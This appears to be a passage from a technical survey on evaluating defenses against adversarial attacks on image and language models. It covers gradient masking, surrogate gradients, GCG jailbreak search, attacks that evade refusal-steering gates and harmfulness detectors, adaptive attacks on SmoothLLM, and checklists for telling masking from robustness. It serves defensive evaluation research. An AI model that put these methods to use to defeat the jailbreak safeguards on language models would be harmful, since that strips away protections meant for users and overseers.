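A sigmoid, σ((s − θ)/T), is the natural stand-in for a gate. It rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the score s passes the threshold θ. The temperature T sets the width of the rise, and the sigmoid's slope is σ(1 − σ)/T. In the toy gate, the score is the input x itself, θ is 0.5, and the loss is 5 when the gate is on and 1 when it is off. The table shows the derivative of the loss under different stand-ins.

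| x | Distance from θ | True | Sigmoid, T = 0.1 | Sigmoid, T = 1 | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 | 9.4 | 1.0 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 4 |
| 1.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.0018 | 0.79 | 4 |

At a distance of 0.05 from the threshold, the sigmoid with T = 0.1 gives a strong signal. At a distance of 1, its slope is about 5,000 times smaller. An attack that uses only the gradient's sign could still follow this slope if x affected the loss in no other way. But suppose that raising x also lowers the loss by 0.01 per unit through another path. The total gradient at x = 1.5 is then 0.0018 − 0.01, which is negative, so gradient descent moves x away from the threshold.

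A higher temperature or the identity avoids this but can overstate the benefit of closing the gate. If the attacker may move x by at most 0.2 from 0.9, the threshold is out of reach and any gradient toward it misdirects the attack. The temperature also has to suit the scale of the score. CAST's gate on Hermes 2 Pro opens for scores below 0.048, so a sigmoid with T = 0.1 would have nearly the same slope at every score that opens it. Because this gate opens below its threshold, the sigmoid would also have to decrease as the score rises.

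*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) shows that a surrogate such as the sigmoid's slope can be read as the gradient of a noisy network. If the defense added logistic noise (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails) to the score before each comparison, the gate would be on with probability σ((s − θ)/T), and the surrogate is the exact slope of that probability. At T = 0.1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so a score at distance 1 from the threshold is more than five standard deviations away.

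The toy gate also shows why the sigmoid should be used only on the backward pass. At x = 0.55 the sigmoid is 0.62, so using it on the forward pass would give a loss of 1 + 4 · 0.62 = 3.49, while the defended model's loss is 5. The lower figure is for a model steered at 62 percent strength, and the real defense never steers at that strength.

Even with a good sigmoid, BPDA can miss the benefit of closing a gate. Backpropagation multiplies the sigmoid's slope by the effect of slightly weakening the steering, when what matters to the attacker is the effect of removing it. Suppose the loss depends on the steering strength f as 5 − 4(1 − f)². It is 5 at full strength and 1 with no steering, but its derivative at f = 1 is zero. The surrogate gradient through the gate is then zero at any temperature. This could happen in a model that refuses so firmly that slightly weaker steering makes no difference.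 The attacker can instead run the model with and without steering and use

(L_on − L_off) · σ′(s) · ∇s,

where σ′(s) is the slope of the sigmoid at score s. This replaces the term that the step function removed, for the price of an extra forward pass.

No surrogate gradient is best everywhere. In the 2013 paper on stochastic neurons, training worked better with the plain identity than with the sigmoid's derivative included. In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), using the identity in the hidden layer kept test accuracy below about 93 percent, while a different estimator exceeded 98 percent. Both results concern training, but attacks also require choosing a surrogate. For networks whose units fire only above a threshold, *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attacking with the surrogate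 used in training can give a false sense of security, and tries several surrogates on each input until one succeeds.

Evaluators should then combine the results input by input. If one surrogate breaks the defense on half the inputs and another breaks it on the other half, the best single surrogate has an ASR of 50 percent, but an attacker who tries both reaches 100 percent.

### Stand-ins for projections

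A fixed projection needs no approximate gradient because its Jacobian gives the exact change in output for a step of any size. Replacing that Jacobian with the identity can make an attack fail. In the badly conditioned version of the AlphaSteer example, h' = (h₁ + 20h₂, h₂), and an attacker might try to minimize h'₁ − h'₂. The defense changes h = (1, 0.2) to (5, 0.2), so the loss is 4.8. The identity gives the gradient (1, −1). Subtracting 0.1 times that gradient moves h to (0.9, 0.3) and raises the loss to 6.6, because the identity leaves out the extra steering caused by the larger h₂. The exact gradient is (1, 19), and subtracting 0.01 times that lowers the loss from 4.8 to 1.18.

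Plain steering can move h a long way, but its Jacobian is exactly the identity. The identity becomes inaccurate when the size or direction of the change depends on h, as it does with ASTRA's correction. In the earlier example, that correction reversed the sign of the slope.

When a defense selects one of several projections, only the selection needs an approximate gradient, because each projection can be differentiated exactly. One possible approximation replaces the selection with weights on the projections, computed as sigmoids of the differences between their scores, so that the gradient includes the effect of switching between projections.

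### Identity and learned stand-ins in practice

The identity can fail badly as a gradient approximation for diffusion purifiers. These purifiers add noise to an image and then use a generative model to remove it, which can change many details. In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three of them on CIFAR-10 with two attacks that averaged over the purifier's randomness. One attack used the identity, and the other computed gradients through a surrogate of the purification process.

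| Purifier | Accuracy, identity (percent) | Accuracy, gradients through the process (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.9 | 48.0 |
| GDMP | 79.9 | 36.7 |
| GNS | 88.4 | 56.1 |

An evaluator who had run only the first attack would have overstated the accuracy of every purifier by more than 30 points.

An attacker can train a stand-in instead of choosing one by hand. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied defenses that compress and decompress an image before classifying it. They trained a U-Net, a network that maps images to images, to imitate each compression method, and used the U-Net on the backward pass. The table gives ImageNet accuracy when the attacker may change each pixel by up to 4/255. In the last two rows, realism means how natural the decompressed images look.

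| Compression method | No attack | Method's own gradient | Identity | Learned stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 78.8 | 10.9 | 1.0 |
| JPEG | 70.3 | 8.7 | 18.7 | 5.2 |
| ELIC | 60.0 | 16.4 | 40.0 | 18.0 |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 11.8 | 44.7 | 24.0 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 16.3 | 39.4 | 29.0 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 35.9 | 56.4 | 47.6 |

Hyperprior is a clear case of masking. Its own gradient was useless to the attack, and replacing it with random noise made almost no difference, but the learned stand-in broke the defense almost completely. In the last four rows, the method's own gradient beat both stand-ins. The learned stand-in beat the identity in every row, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the settings list 100 attack steps for the learned stand-in and 10 for the identity.

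None of the attacks worked well against CRDR with high realism, and Räber and colleagues conclude that realistic reconstruction provides genuine robustness. Their own longer attacks weaken this claim but don't refute it. With 400 steps instead of 10, accuracy fell from 36.1 to 19.2 percent. Accuracy with low realism fell to 7.7 percent, so the high-realism version still kept a larger share of its original accuracy, about 31 percent compared with 17. But adding CRDR to eleven already robust classifiers lowered their accuracy under attack in every case.

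A shortened copy of the defense can also serve as the stand-in. Räber and colleagues tested a defense that applies JPEG compression 50 times. An attack that computed gradients through all 50 rounds left accuracy at 67.9 percent. Computing them through a single round lowered accuracy to 7.1 percent, about the same as for a defense with only one round, so the other 49 rounds had mostly masked the gradient.

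Learned stand-ins also have limits. Räber and colleagues trained a U-Net to imitate a diffusion purifier and used it to attack 100 images, but accuracy was 68 percent before the attack and 69 percent after. They suspect that the U-Net could not capture how much the purifier's output varies from run to run. When they allowed a far larger change of 64/255, the attack reduced accuracy to 12 percent, compared with 27 percent for random noise. They interpret this as no usable gradient signal, though the difference from random noise suggests there was a little. Backpropagating through a shortened version of the purifier worked much better, leaving about 20 percent accuracy at 8/255, but attacking 64 images this way took two days on two high-end processors.

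### What a failed surrogate attack leaves undecided

If the attack on the diffusion purifier had stopped at the U-Net, its failure would have looked like robustness. An attack that uses a surrogate can fail because the defense works or because the surrogate's gradient points in the wrong direction, and the success rate alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. Dhillon and Carlini caution that attacks often do worse with BPDA than without it, so a failed BPDA attack doesn't rule out success with ordinary gradients.

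Further experiments can sometimes show why a defense keeps some accuracy under an approximate-gradient attack. ME-Net, an image defense, randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image. Its designers attacked it using the identity as the approximation, which left 35 percent accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues added EOT and reduced this to 15 percent. To explain the remaining accuracy, they checked whether the reconstruction was close to the identity and found that for one version it was not. However, the attack was slightly weaker when they used a stand-in for the reconstruction step alone. They then attacked the classifier without the defense in front of it and could not get its accuracy below 10 percent. Training on damaged images had made the classifier itself somewhat robust, so a better stand-in would probably not have reduced accuracy much further.

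An attack can also fail because of its objective. One defense detects adversarial images by how much the classifier's scores change when noise is added. An attack using EOT handled the noise correctly but pushed the classifier toward unusually high confidence, which the detector flagged. Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective so that the adversarial image's scores resembled those of an ordinary image from another class. With EOT, the new objective evaded the detector every time, although the designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4 percent.

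In a language model, the attack's target text can cause the same problem even when the gradients are exact. One white-box test in *CounterSteer* optimized prompts through the defended model to make it call a tool with a value chosen by the attacker. Only one of 52 attempts succeeded, and it produced the same output as the unoptimized attack. *CounterSteer* does not report this as robustness, because the target text had the model call the tool without reasoning first, while in all 306 observed real compromises the model had reasoned before the call. The low success rate could therefore reflect either an effective defense or a poorly chosen target.

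## Why attacks on text prompts can fail without gradient masking

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, by Preethi Carmel Bosco and Gopalakrishnan Srinivasan, GCG succeeded on 41 percent of harmful requests to Mistral-7B, 6.7 percent of those to Qwen2.5-7B and none of those to Llama-3.1-8B, with the same settings and budget. None of the three models was running a latent defense, so nothing had masked their gradients. Some prompts did work on Llama. A fixed template that dictates how the answer should begin succeeded on about 25 percent of requests. Bosco and Srinivasan tested their own defense against GCG on Mistral but not on the other two transformers. A defense can't lower a success rate that is already zero, and an evaluator who ran GCG only on a defended Llama could easily have credited the defense with the result.

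### What a token's gradient estimates

Software normally finds a token's embedding by looking up a row in a table, and a lookup has no derivative. But multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else, gives the same row. As *ADAPT* (2026) explains, the multiplication can be differentiated, so an attack can compute a gradient with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. If u is the current embedding and wⱼ is token j's row in the table, the entry for token j is wⱼ·∇L(u), and the estimated effect of replacing token i with token j is

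(wⱼ − wᵢ)·∇L(u).

This linear estimate is accurate only for small changes in the embedding, and a swap is a large one.

Suppose each embedding is a single number u and the loss is (u − 1.5)². The current token's embedding is 0, where the loss is 2.25 and the slope is −3.

| Replacement at | Estimated change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | +6 | +10 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 |
| 3 | −9 | 0 |

The gradient correctly points toward lower loss, but ranking tokens by it puts the token at 3 first, and swapping to that token doesn't reduce the loss. An attack that tried only the top-ranked token would stay at a loss of 2.25, while one that tried the top two would find the token at 1 and reduce the loss to 0.25.

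*Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) gives this gap between continuous gradients and discrete tokens as the reason GCG has to check its candidates by running the model. Those checks take most of the attack's time.

An attack's success also depends heavily on how it searches for a prompt. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* compares four gradient-based attacks that try to make undefended Vicuna-7B output exact harmful strings. PEZ and GBDA never succeeded, so a test using only PEZ would have made this undefended model look fully robust. AutoPrompt succeeded 25 percent of the time and GCG 88 percent, although the two algorithms are nearly the same. At each step, AutoPrompt tries replacements at only one position in the prompt, while GCG tries them at all the positions it may change.

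### What GCG can still do when the gradient is zero

*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) divides each GCG step into two stages. The first uses the gradient to filter out most token replacements, and the second selects among the rest by their loss. In a standard run, filtering takes one backward pass and selection takes 512 forward passes. A defense that blocks gradients disables the filter, but selection still uses the defended model's actual loss.

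When the gradient is zero, every replacement token has the same estimated effect, so GCG's shortlist is arbitrary. If the software breaks ties at random, GCG becomes a random search. If it breaks them by position in the vocabulary, the search may be limited to the same few hundred tokens at every step, out of about 32,000 in a model like Llama. An evaluator who finds a zero gradient should randomize the shortlist before drawing any conclusion from the attack's failure.

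How much the loss of the filter hurts depends on how rare useful replacements are. If one replacement in 1,000 lowers the loss, a random batch of 512 contains at least one of them about 40 percent of the time. If a good gradient filter raised the share to one in 50, nearly every batch would contain one. The attack without a filter is slower, but it still makes progress. At the other extreme, *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) runs GCG with a vocabulary of two tokens. Any shortlist of two or more then contains the whole vocabulary, so the ranking has no effect, and masking the gradient would make no difference at all. (The paper uses a shortlist of one to give the gradient a role.)

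The original version of GCG also moves to the best candidate in the batch even when that candidate is worse than the current prompt. If the shortlist is arbitrary, this can undo earlier progress. The version in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* keeps the current prompt unless a candidate improves on it, which is safer when the gradient may be unreliable.

Forward passes show the benefit of closing a gate only if a single swap moves the score past the threshold. In the toy gate above, if x starts at 0.9 and no swap changes it by more than 0.1, every candidate has a loss of 5, so the attack has no basis for choosing among them. It then needs larger changes, or an objective that includes the score itself.

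The shortlist also doesn't have to come from the defended model's own gradient. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) trains a linear map to predict the gradient from activations recorded on a forward pass, and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged. An evaluator could also build the shortlist from the undefended model's gradient, or from a surrogate gradient, and score the candidates with the defense running. This is the text equivalent of BPDA, except that a bad surrogate only wastes candidates, because the attack selects among them using the real loss.

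An attack on text prompts can succeed without gradients, even against a model trained to resist GCG, the best-known gradient attack on text. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) wrote a prompt template by hand, sometimes adapting it to the model, and then changed a suffix at random to raise the probability of a compliant first word. They reported an ASR of 100 percent on twelve models, with GPT-4 as the judge. One of the twelve was R2D2, which had been trained to resist GCG. The template contributed to the attack's success, so the result doesn't measure the effect of random search alone.

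### Image inputs as a cleaner test

Researchers can use vision-language models to separate gradient masking from the difficulty of searching text, because PGD can apply the gradient directly to an image's pixels, without shortlisting candidate tokens.

Small changes to many pixels also add up. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the loss has a slope of 0.001 with respect to each, changing every number by 0.03 in the right direction lowers the loss by about 4.5, and each change is small enough for the gradient to predict its effect fairly well. A text attack instead makes a few large changes.

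Suppose PGD on images almost always succeeds against an undefended model but fails once the defense is running. The difficulty of searching discrete text can't explain the failure, because the attack didn't search text. The defense may have masked the gradient, it may be robust, or the attack may have used an unsuitable objective. This test is possible for ASTRA and NullSteer because both protect models that accept images. For a text-only model, an attack that changes the embeddings directly can provide a similar test.

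The result for images may not carry over to text. An image can push activations to values that no prompt produces, and a tanh clamp that is saturated at those values may pass most of the gradient on ordinary text. The clamp may also saturate on text but not on images. An evaluator who finds masking on one kind of input should measure the clamp's slopes on the other before assuming that the gradient is masked there too.

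### A claim that GCG cannot attack a non-differentiable defense

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that GCG failed against its defense and offers a proof that GCG could not be adapted to it. SmoothLLM edits the prompt rather than the activations, so it is not a latent defense, but the argument would apply equally to any gate.

SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge marks each answer as a jailbreak or not. SmoothLLM then returns a randomly chosen answer that matches the majority verdict. It works against GCG because GCG's suffixes are fragile. For some kinds of edit, changing 10 percent of a suffix's characters reduced the attack's success rate to below 1 percent.

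According to the proposition, SmoothLLM is a non-differentiable function of its input and therefore "cannot be adaptively attacked by GCG". The proof cites the random sampling and the majority vote, which is a step function. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024, posted online in 2025), repeats the proposition word for word.

The premise is correct, and it does mean that an attacker cannot run GCG unchanged by backpropagating through the complete system. But the same reasoning would wrongly imply that GCG cannot attack an undefended model. The attacker's goal there is also a yes-or-no verdict, and GCG minimizes −log p(y | x) instead, as Robey and colleagues explain. An attacker can replace SmoothLLM's vote with a smoother objective in the same way.

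One candidate is the probability r that the model complies with a randomly edited copy. With ten copies, the attacker succeeds only if the model complies with at least six.

| Chance r that one copy succeeds | Chance of winning the vote |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 percent |
| 0.6 | 63 percent |
| 0.8 | 97 percent |

The vote is a step function, but the chance of winning it rises smoothly with r. An attacker can therefore look for prompts that still work after the edits by minimizing the average loss over edited copies, as EOT does for randomized image defenses.

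Robey and colleagues tried this despite the proposition. Editing characters can change how many tokens a prompt contains, so the gradients from different copies had different sizes and couldn't be averaged. They built a surrogate that replaces whole tokens instead of characters, ran GCG on it, and tested the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM. The suffixes were no more successful than ones optimized on the undefended model. The abstract of the later journal version still describes SmoothLLM as resistant to adaptive GCG attacks, an experimental claim that is weaker than the proposition.

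The experiment leaves room for a stronger attack. Changing a character can split one familiar token into several unfamiliar ones, so a suffix that still works after token replacements may fail after character edits. The mismatch in size affects only the gradients. Each edited copy still has a single number as its loss, so an attacker could take the shortlist from the surrogate and score the candidates on real character edits. With ten copies per candidate, a step would need 5,120 forward passes instead of 512, which is a lot of compute but feasible.

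Attacks that don't use gradients give more direct evidence that SmoothLLM's protection is limited. Robey and colleagues tested PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request to persuade another to comply. Bosco and Srinivasan tested fixed templates on Falcon-Mamba.

| Attack | Model | ASR, no defense (percent) | ASR, SmoothLLM (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Vicuna | 58 | 1 |
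| PAIR | Vicuna | 82 | 47 |
| PAIR | GPT-4 | 50 | 25 |
| Dictated opening | Falcon-Mamba | 98 | 62 |
| Persona roleplay | Falcon-Mamba | 81.5 | 72 |
| Fictional framing | Falcon-Mamba | 87 | 86.5 |

SmoothLLM stops nearly all of GCG's suffixes, but many fluent prompts still work, probably because they still make sense with a few wrong letters. None of these attacks was adapted to the defense. Even if the proposition were true, it would rule out one method of finding successful prompts without showing how many exist.

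### A gradient missing only from the software

In Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, only the fast code blocks backpropagation. A suffix found using the slower, differentiable code should also work on the fast code, because their outputs differ only by small rounding differences. The missing gradient therefore doesn't protect the model.

Bosco and Srinivasan used the slow code to test a gated defense. A linear detector scores each prompt once from the model's activations. If the score passes a threshold, the defense adds a refusal direction to the output of selected layers for the whole answer. In the GCG test described above, they optimized the suffixes on the undefended model, so masking by the defense could not have caused the drop in ASR from 22 to 6 percent.

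In a second test, they optimized 100 suffixes with the steering switched on, so the attack could take full account of it. The resulting suffixes had an ASR of 15 percent on the undefended model and 1 percent on the defended one, where the detector flagged all 100 prompts. (A passage elsewhere in the appendix states that they did not adapt GCG to the slower code. It may be left over from an earlier draft.)

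The 1 percent is good evidence that GCG couldn't overpower the steering on this model, but weaker evidence about the detector, because the attack's objective didn't reward lowering the detector's score. A separate attack, using only forward passes, searched for a suffix that lowered this score, which was an average over the prompt's tokens. The detector flagged every harmful prompt before the suffix was added and none afterward, and the ASR rose from 6.7 to 95 percent.

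Bosco and Srinivasan then changed the score to give most weight to the tokens that look most harmful, so that harmless-looking additions could no longer dilute it. The new detector flagged every prompt with the old suffix, and a new 200-round search against it also failed. This failure is as ambiguous as that of any other text search, although there is a reason to expect it here, since an added suffix can't change the activations of the tokens before it.

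### Stronger searches against twelve defenses

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack on the twelve published defenses they tested in 2025. The first followed gradients. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attack texts that worked. The third had a language model vary a population of attack texts and kept the best ones. The fourth was a public contest with more than 500 participants. For each defense, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed.

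The defenses included special instructions in the prompt, further training on known attacks, separate detectors, and hidden test tasks. Some protect against prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads. Two of the instruction-based defenses had an ASR as low as 1 percent on a standard set of attacks, but the search raised it above 95 percent for both. The search also raised the ASR of a training-based defense from 2 to 96 percent. The most resistant of the four detectors let 71 percent of attacks through.

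They describe gradient attacks on text as still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. But against one defense, a carefully optimized system prompt, the gradient attack had a 96 percent success rate, close to the 98 percent achieved by reinforcement learning. The other automated attacks weren't exhaustive either. On a selected subset of cases, the search attack succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every case.

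These results do not show that the twelve defenses masked gradients, because many of the original evaluations only replayed old prompts or ran a general-purpose attack on a small budget. None of the twelve edits activations at inference time, so the results apply to latent defenses only as a warning about evaluation methods. For example, GCG's slow progress against AlphaSteer could come from a distorted gradient, the difficulty of searching text, or real robustness, and running the same attack for longer may not show which.

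## Tests that tell masked gradients from robustness

When a gradient attack fails, evaluators can often find out why by running a second attack that should do predictably better or worse than the first. Athalye and colleagues described five warning signs of this kind in 2018, and researchers have used them as a checklist since.

### Five warning signs

A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one. The iterative attack can take the same first step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck. For a latent defense, an evaluator can compare one large step with many small ones on images or embeddings. GCG has no natural one-step version, since even its first step tries hundreds of candidates. The iterative attack can also lose because of bad settings. Ten steps of 0.001 move a pixel by at most 0.01, while a single step can move it by 0.03 if the limit allows.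 Flawed software can have the same effect. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) found that the PGD code in four popular attack libraries returned the last input it reached, even if an earlier one had succeeded.

Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks, because a white-box attacker can always ignore the gradients and run the black-box attack. For a latent defense, the cleanest comparison is between GCG and the same search with a random shortlist, using equal numbers of forward passes. Comparing GCG with fluent prompts written by a language model is less informative, because the two attacks differ in much more than their use of gradients. Gradient attacks on text, which Nasr and colleagues call brittle, can also lose to black-box attacks when there is no defense. Judge errors can also create a gap. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking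 Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a rule-based judge put the ASR at 16.8 percent for Llama-3-8B and 40.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, while a judge that assessed the content of the answers put them at 17.2 and 18.4 percent. A similar error that favored one attack over another could easily be mistaken for masking.

An attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed against an image classifier, since it can replace the image with one from another class. The closest equivalent for a language model is an unlimited attack on the embeddings, but the argument is weaker there because a cap that is always on can rule out some activations whatever the input. In the earlier example of a cap along one direction, no input could bring the loss below 4. A more ordinary reason for an unlimited attack to fail is poor settings. Pintor and colleagues ran unlimited attacks on a robust image classifier by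 Yair Carmon and others, and these failed on three or four of ten images, depending on the loss function. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* removed the limit from ordinary PGD and fooled what appears to be the same classifier every time.

Random sampling should not find successful attacks that a gradient attack misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the permitted range; for a text model, an evaluator could try random suffixes. Even without masked gradients, random sampling can find attacks that the gradient attack misses because it gets more tries. Chat models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model that complies with a request once in 1,000 answers will almost certainly comply at least once in 10,000 random trials. If GCG gets only one answer per request, the comparison is unfair. A judge that mistakes one refusal in 1,000 for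 a jailbreak skews the comparison in the same way.

Finally, a larger budget should help the attacker, because it permits everything a smaller one does. The budget can be the distance an embedding may move or the length of a suffix. But longer suffixes are harder to search. With 512 candidates per step, GCG tries about 26 replacements at each of 20 positions, but only about 5 at each of 100. The tested range may also be too short. In the toy gate, an attacker who starts at x = 0.9 gains nothing when the budget rises from 0.1 to 0.3, but gets the full benefit once it reaches 0.4.

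Many of these innocent explanations apply equally to an undefended model, so evaluators should repeat each comparison with the defense switched off. If random search beats GCG by the same margin on the undefended model, the defense probably didn't cause the margin. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues similarly recommend weakening defenses that have adjustable constants and checking that attacks begin to succeed. For steering, this means lowering the strength toward zero, and an attack that still fails at zero is broken or too weak.

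### What the checklist misses

Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs might not cover every case, and the 2019 guide calls its own longer checklist neither necessary nor sufficient. Several designers still took the absence of all five signs as evidence that their defense didn't rely on masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample.

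Their example is Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns how much to add during adversarial training. It showed none of the five signs in its designers' own checks. Popovic and colleagues attacked it on ImageNet with PGD. At each step, they first used the gradient from a single run, then the average gradient over 25 runs (expectation over transformation). The table shows accuracy under attack for the version that adds noise to the weights and learns one noise level per layer.

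| ResNet-50 network | Allowed change | PGD (percent) | PGD with averaging (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 2/255 | 65.4 | no randomness to average |
| With noise injection | 2/255 | 70.3 | 62.7 |
| Adversarial training only | 4/255 | 50.9 | no randomness to average |
| With noise injection | 4/255 | 60.6 | 44.5 |

Popovic and colleagues tested sixteen combinations of network, noise type and allowed change. In all of them, noise seemed to help against ordinary PGD but hurt against PGD with averaging. Much of the remaining accuracy is probably real, because it comes from adversarial training. Adversarial training may also explain why the checklist tests showed no problem, since the gradients were good enough for attacks to behave normally but too poor to reveal the damage done by the noise.

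A gated latent defense could pass these tests in a similar way. Suppose large changes to the embeddings can overpower the refusal vector. Iterative attacks will then beat one-step attacks, larger budgets will help, and unlimited attacks will reach 100 percent. Random sampling will probably find nothing in so many dimensions, and black-box attacks may do worse than white-box ones. But a much smaller change might be enough to close the gate, and an attack that follows the gradient would never find it. The measured ASR at small budgets would then be too low, and the tests would not detect the error.

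Some signs can also be absent in plain cases of masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on one-step attacks. Its accuracy was 71 percent without any attack, 77 percent under a one-step attack and 0 under PGD. The iterative attack therefore did better than the one-step attack, as it should, even though the gradient at the original image was misleading. Another sign did appear when doubling the one-step attack's budget raised accuracy to 88.5 percent. A second network, trained with clipped gradients, kept 11.5 percent accuracy under PGD and 41 percent under a black-box attack. PGD was the stronger of the two, as expected without masking, but AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, reduced accuracy to 0.

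Training can also mask gradients when no component of the network blocks them, so reading the code won't reveal the masking. In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) studied networks trained with clipped and noisy weight updates to protect the privacy of the training data. With heavy noise and a high clipping limit, PGD's success rate on one network leveled off after about ten steps without reaching 100 percent. Boenisch and colleagues attribute such results to masked gradients, though earlier researchers had interpreted them as added robustness. Two of their checks are useful here. More iterations should increase success, and attacks built on a substitute model should not beat direct ones.

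### Comparing derivatives with finite differences

Latent defenses usually consist of a few known operations, so an evaluator can test those operations directly. The basic check is to change the activation h by a distance δ in both directions along a unit vector u and compute

[L(h + δu) − L(h − δu)] / 2δ.

If the derivative is reliable over that distance, the result will be close to ∇L(h)·u, the slope that backpropagation computes. The same formula works with any single output of the defense in place of L. This comparison tests whether the software computes the derivative correctly when δ is small, and whether the derivative is useful to an attacker when δ is large.

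The table applies both to examples from earlier sections.

| Operation and starting point | Slope from backpropagation | Small δ (0.1) | Large δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection removing (0.6, 0.8), first coordinate | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 (any δ) |
| Toy gate at x = 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 4 (δ = 0.5) |
| tanh clamp, 10 from the mean | 0.00018 | 0.00018 | 0.06 (δ = 9) |
| ASTRA example at h₁ = 3, steering strength treated as a constant | 1 | −1 | −1 (δ = 2) |

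The projection passes at every distance. The gate and the clamp pass when the change is small and fail when it is large, which is the pattern masking produces. An evaluator who tried only small changes, as programmers usually do when they check derivatives, would have found no problem with either. ASTRA's example fails at every distance, which points to an error in the attack software rather than masking.

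The choice of u matters as much as the choice of δ. In thousands of dimensions, a random vector has almost no component along any given direction, so random changes rarely move a gate's score or a capped component far. Moving along the vectors that the defense uses works better. For CAST's gate on Hermes 2 Pro, moving h along the condition vector by about 5 percent of its length is enough to close the gate. The evaluator can then measure how much the loss drops.

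Numerical precision limits how small δ can be. Near 10, neighboring numbers in bfloat16 are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.01 to a coordinate of 10 leaves it unchanged and the difference is zero. The check should run in 32-bit arithmetic or higher.

A mismatch at large δ doesn't always indicate masking, because any deep network's loss is curved. The evaluator can avoid this problem by measuring only the change from h to the edited activation h′, without the later layers. If the evaluator measures the whole loss instead, the undefended model can serve as a baseline.

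### Plotting the loss and changing the backward pass

A plot of the loss extends the same idea to two dimensions. The evaluator picks two directions, d₁ and d₂, and computes the loss at x + a·d₁ + b·d₂ over a grid of a and b values. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* points d₁ toward a known successful attack and uses a random d₂ perpendicular to it. For a latent defense, the plot can use activations or embeddings, with d₁ along the defense's own direction if no successful attack is known. A gate would appear as a cliff between two regions, and a saturated clamp as a nearly flat area with a slope beyond it.

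The scale of the plot determines what is visible. The narrow plateaus of k-winners-take-all show up only in a very small window, while a gate's cliff may lie far outside it. A plot covers only two directions out of thousands, so a smooth plot is weaker evidence than a rough one.

To test whether a particular component masks gradients, an evaluator can run the attack twice with the complete defense on the forward pass. One run uses the component's own derivative and the other uses a smooth stand-in, as in BPDA. If the attack does clearly better with the stand-in at the same budget, the component was masking useful gradient. Otherwise the test is inconclusive, because the stand-in may be a poor one. A third run, like the one Räber and colleagues did for Hyperprior, replaces the derivative with random noise to show whether the derivative contributes anything.

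### Planting attacks that must succeed

Another approach tests the attack instead of the defense. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, modify a defended classifier so that every test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then check whether the original attack finds it.

For an image x and a maximum change of ε, the test has four steps:

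1. Sample some points well inside the permitted range around x and at least one point on its boundary.
2. Run them all through the network up to its last layer and record the resulting features.
3. Replace the last layer with a new linear classifier that separates the inner points, including x, from the boundary points without error. Skip the image if this is impossible.
4. Attack the new classifier, starting from x. Each boundary point is a successful attack, so a sound method should find one.

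The test leaves all the layers before the last unchanged, so anything in them that masks gradients is still there. It also records how often random sampling succeeds with a similar number of tries. If random sampling succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to show anything.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defenses, and required an attack to succeed on 95 percent of images. Eleven failed. In one of them, the attack found the planted examples only 4 percent of the time. The code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack, so the attacked model behaved differently from the intended one. Fixing this and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the attack's success rate on the test to 100 percent. The same changes cut the defense's accuracy under attack from 60.15 percent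 to 1 percent or less.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One misused a working attack by moving images away from the classifier's prediction instead of away from the true label, which sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test couldn't reveal this error because the planted classifier makes no mistakes. For the other defense, random sampling succeeded more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers couldn't make the test harder. Four of the improved attacks failed the test but still broke their defenses. A failed test therefore means the evaluation is untrustworthy, while a passed test rules out only one reason to doubt it.

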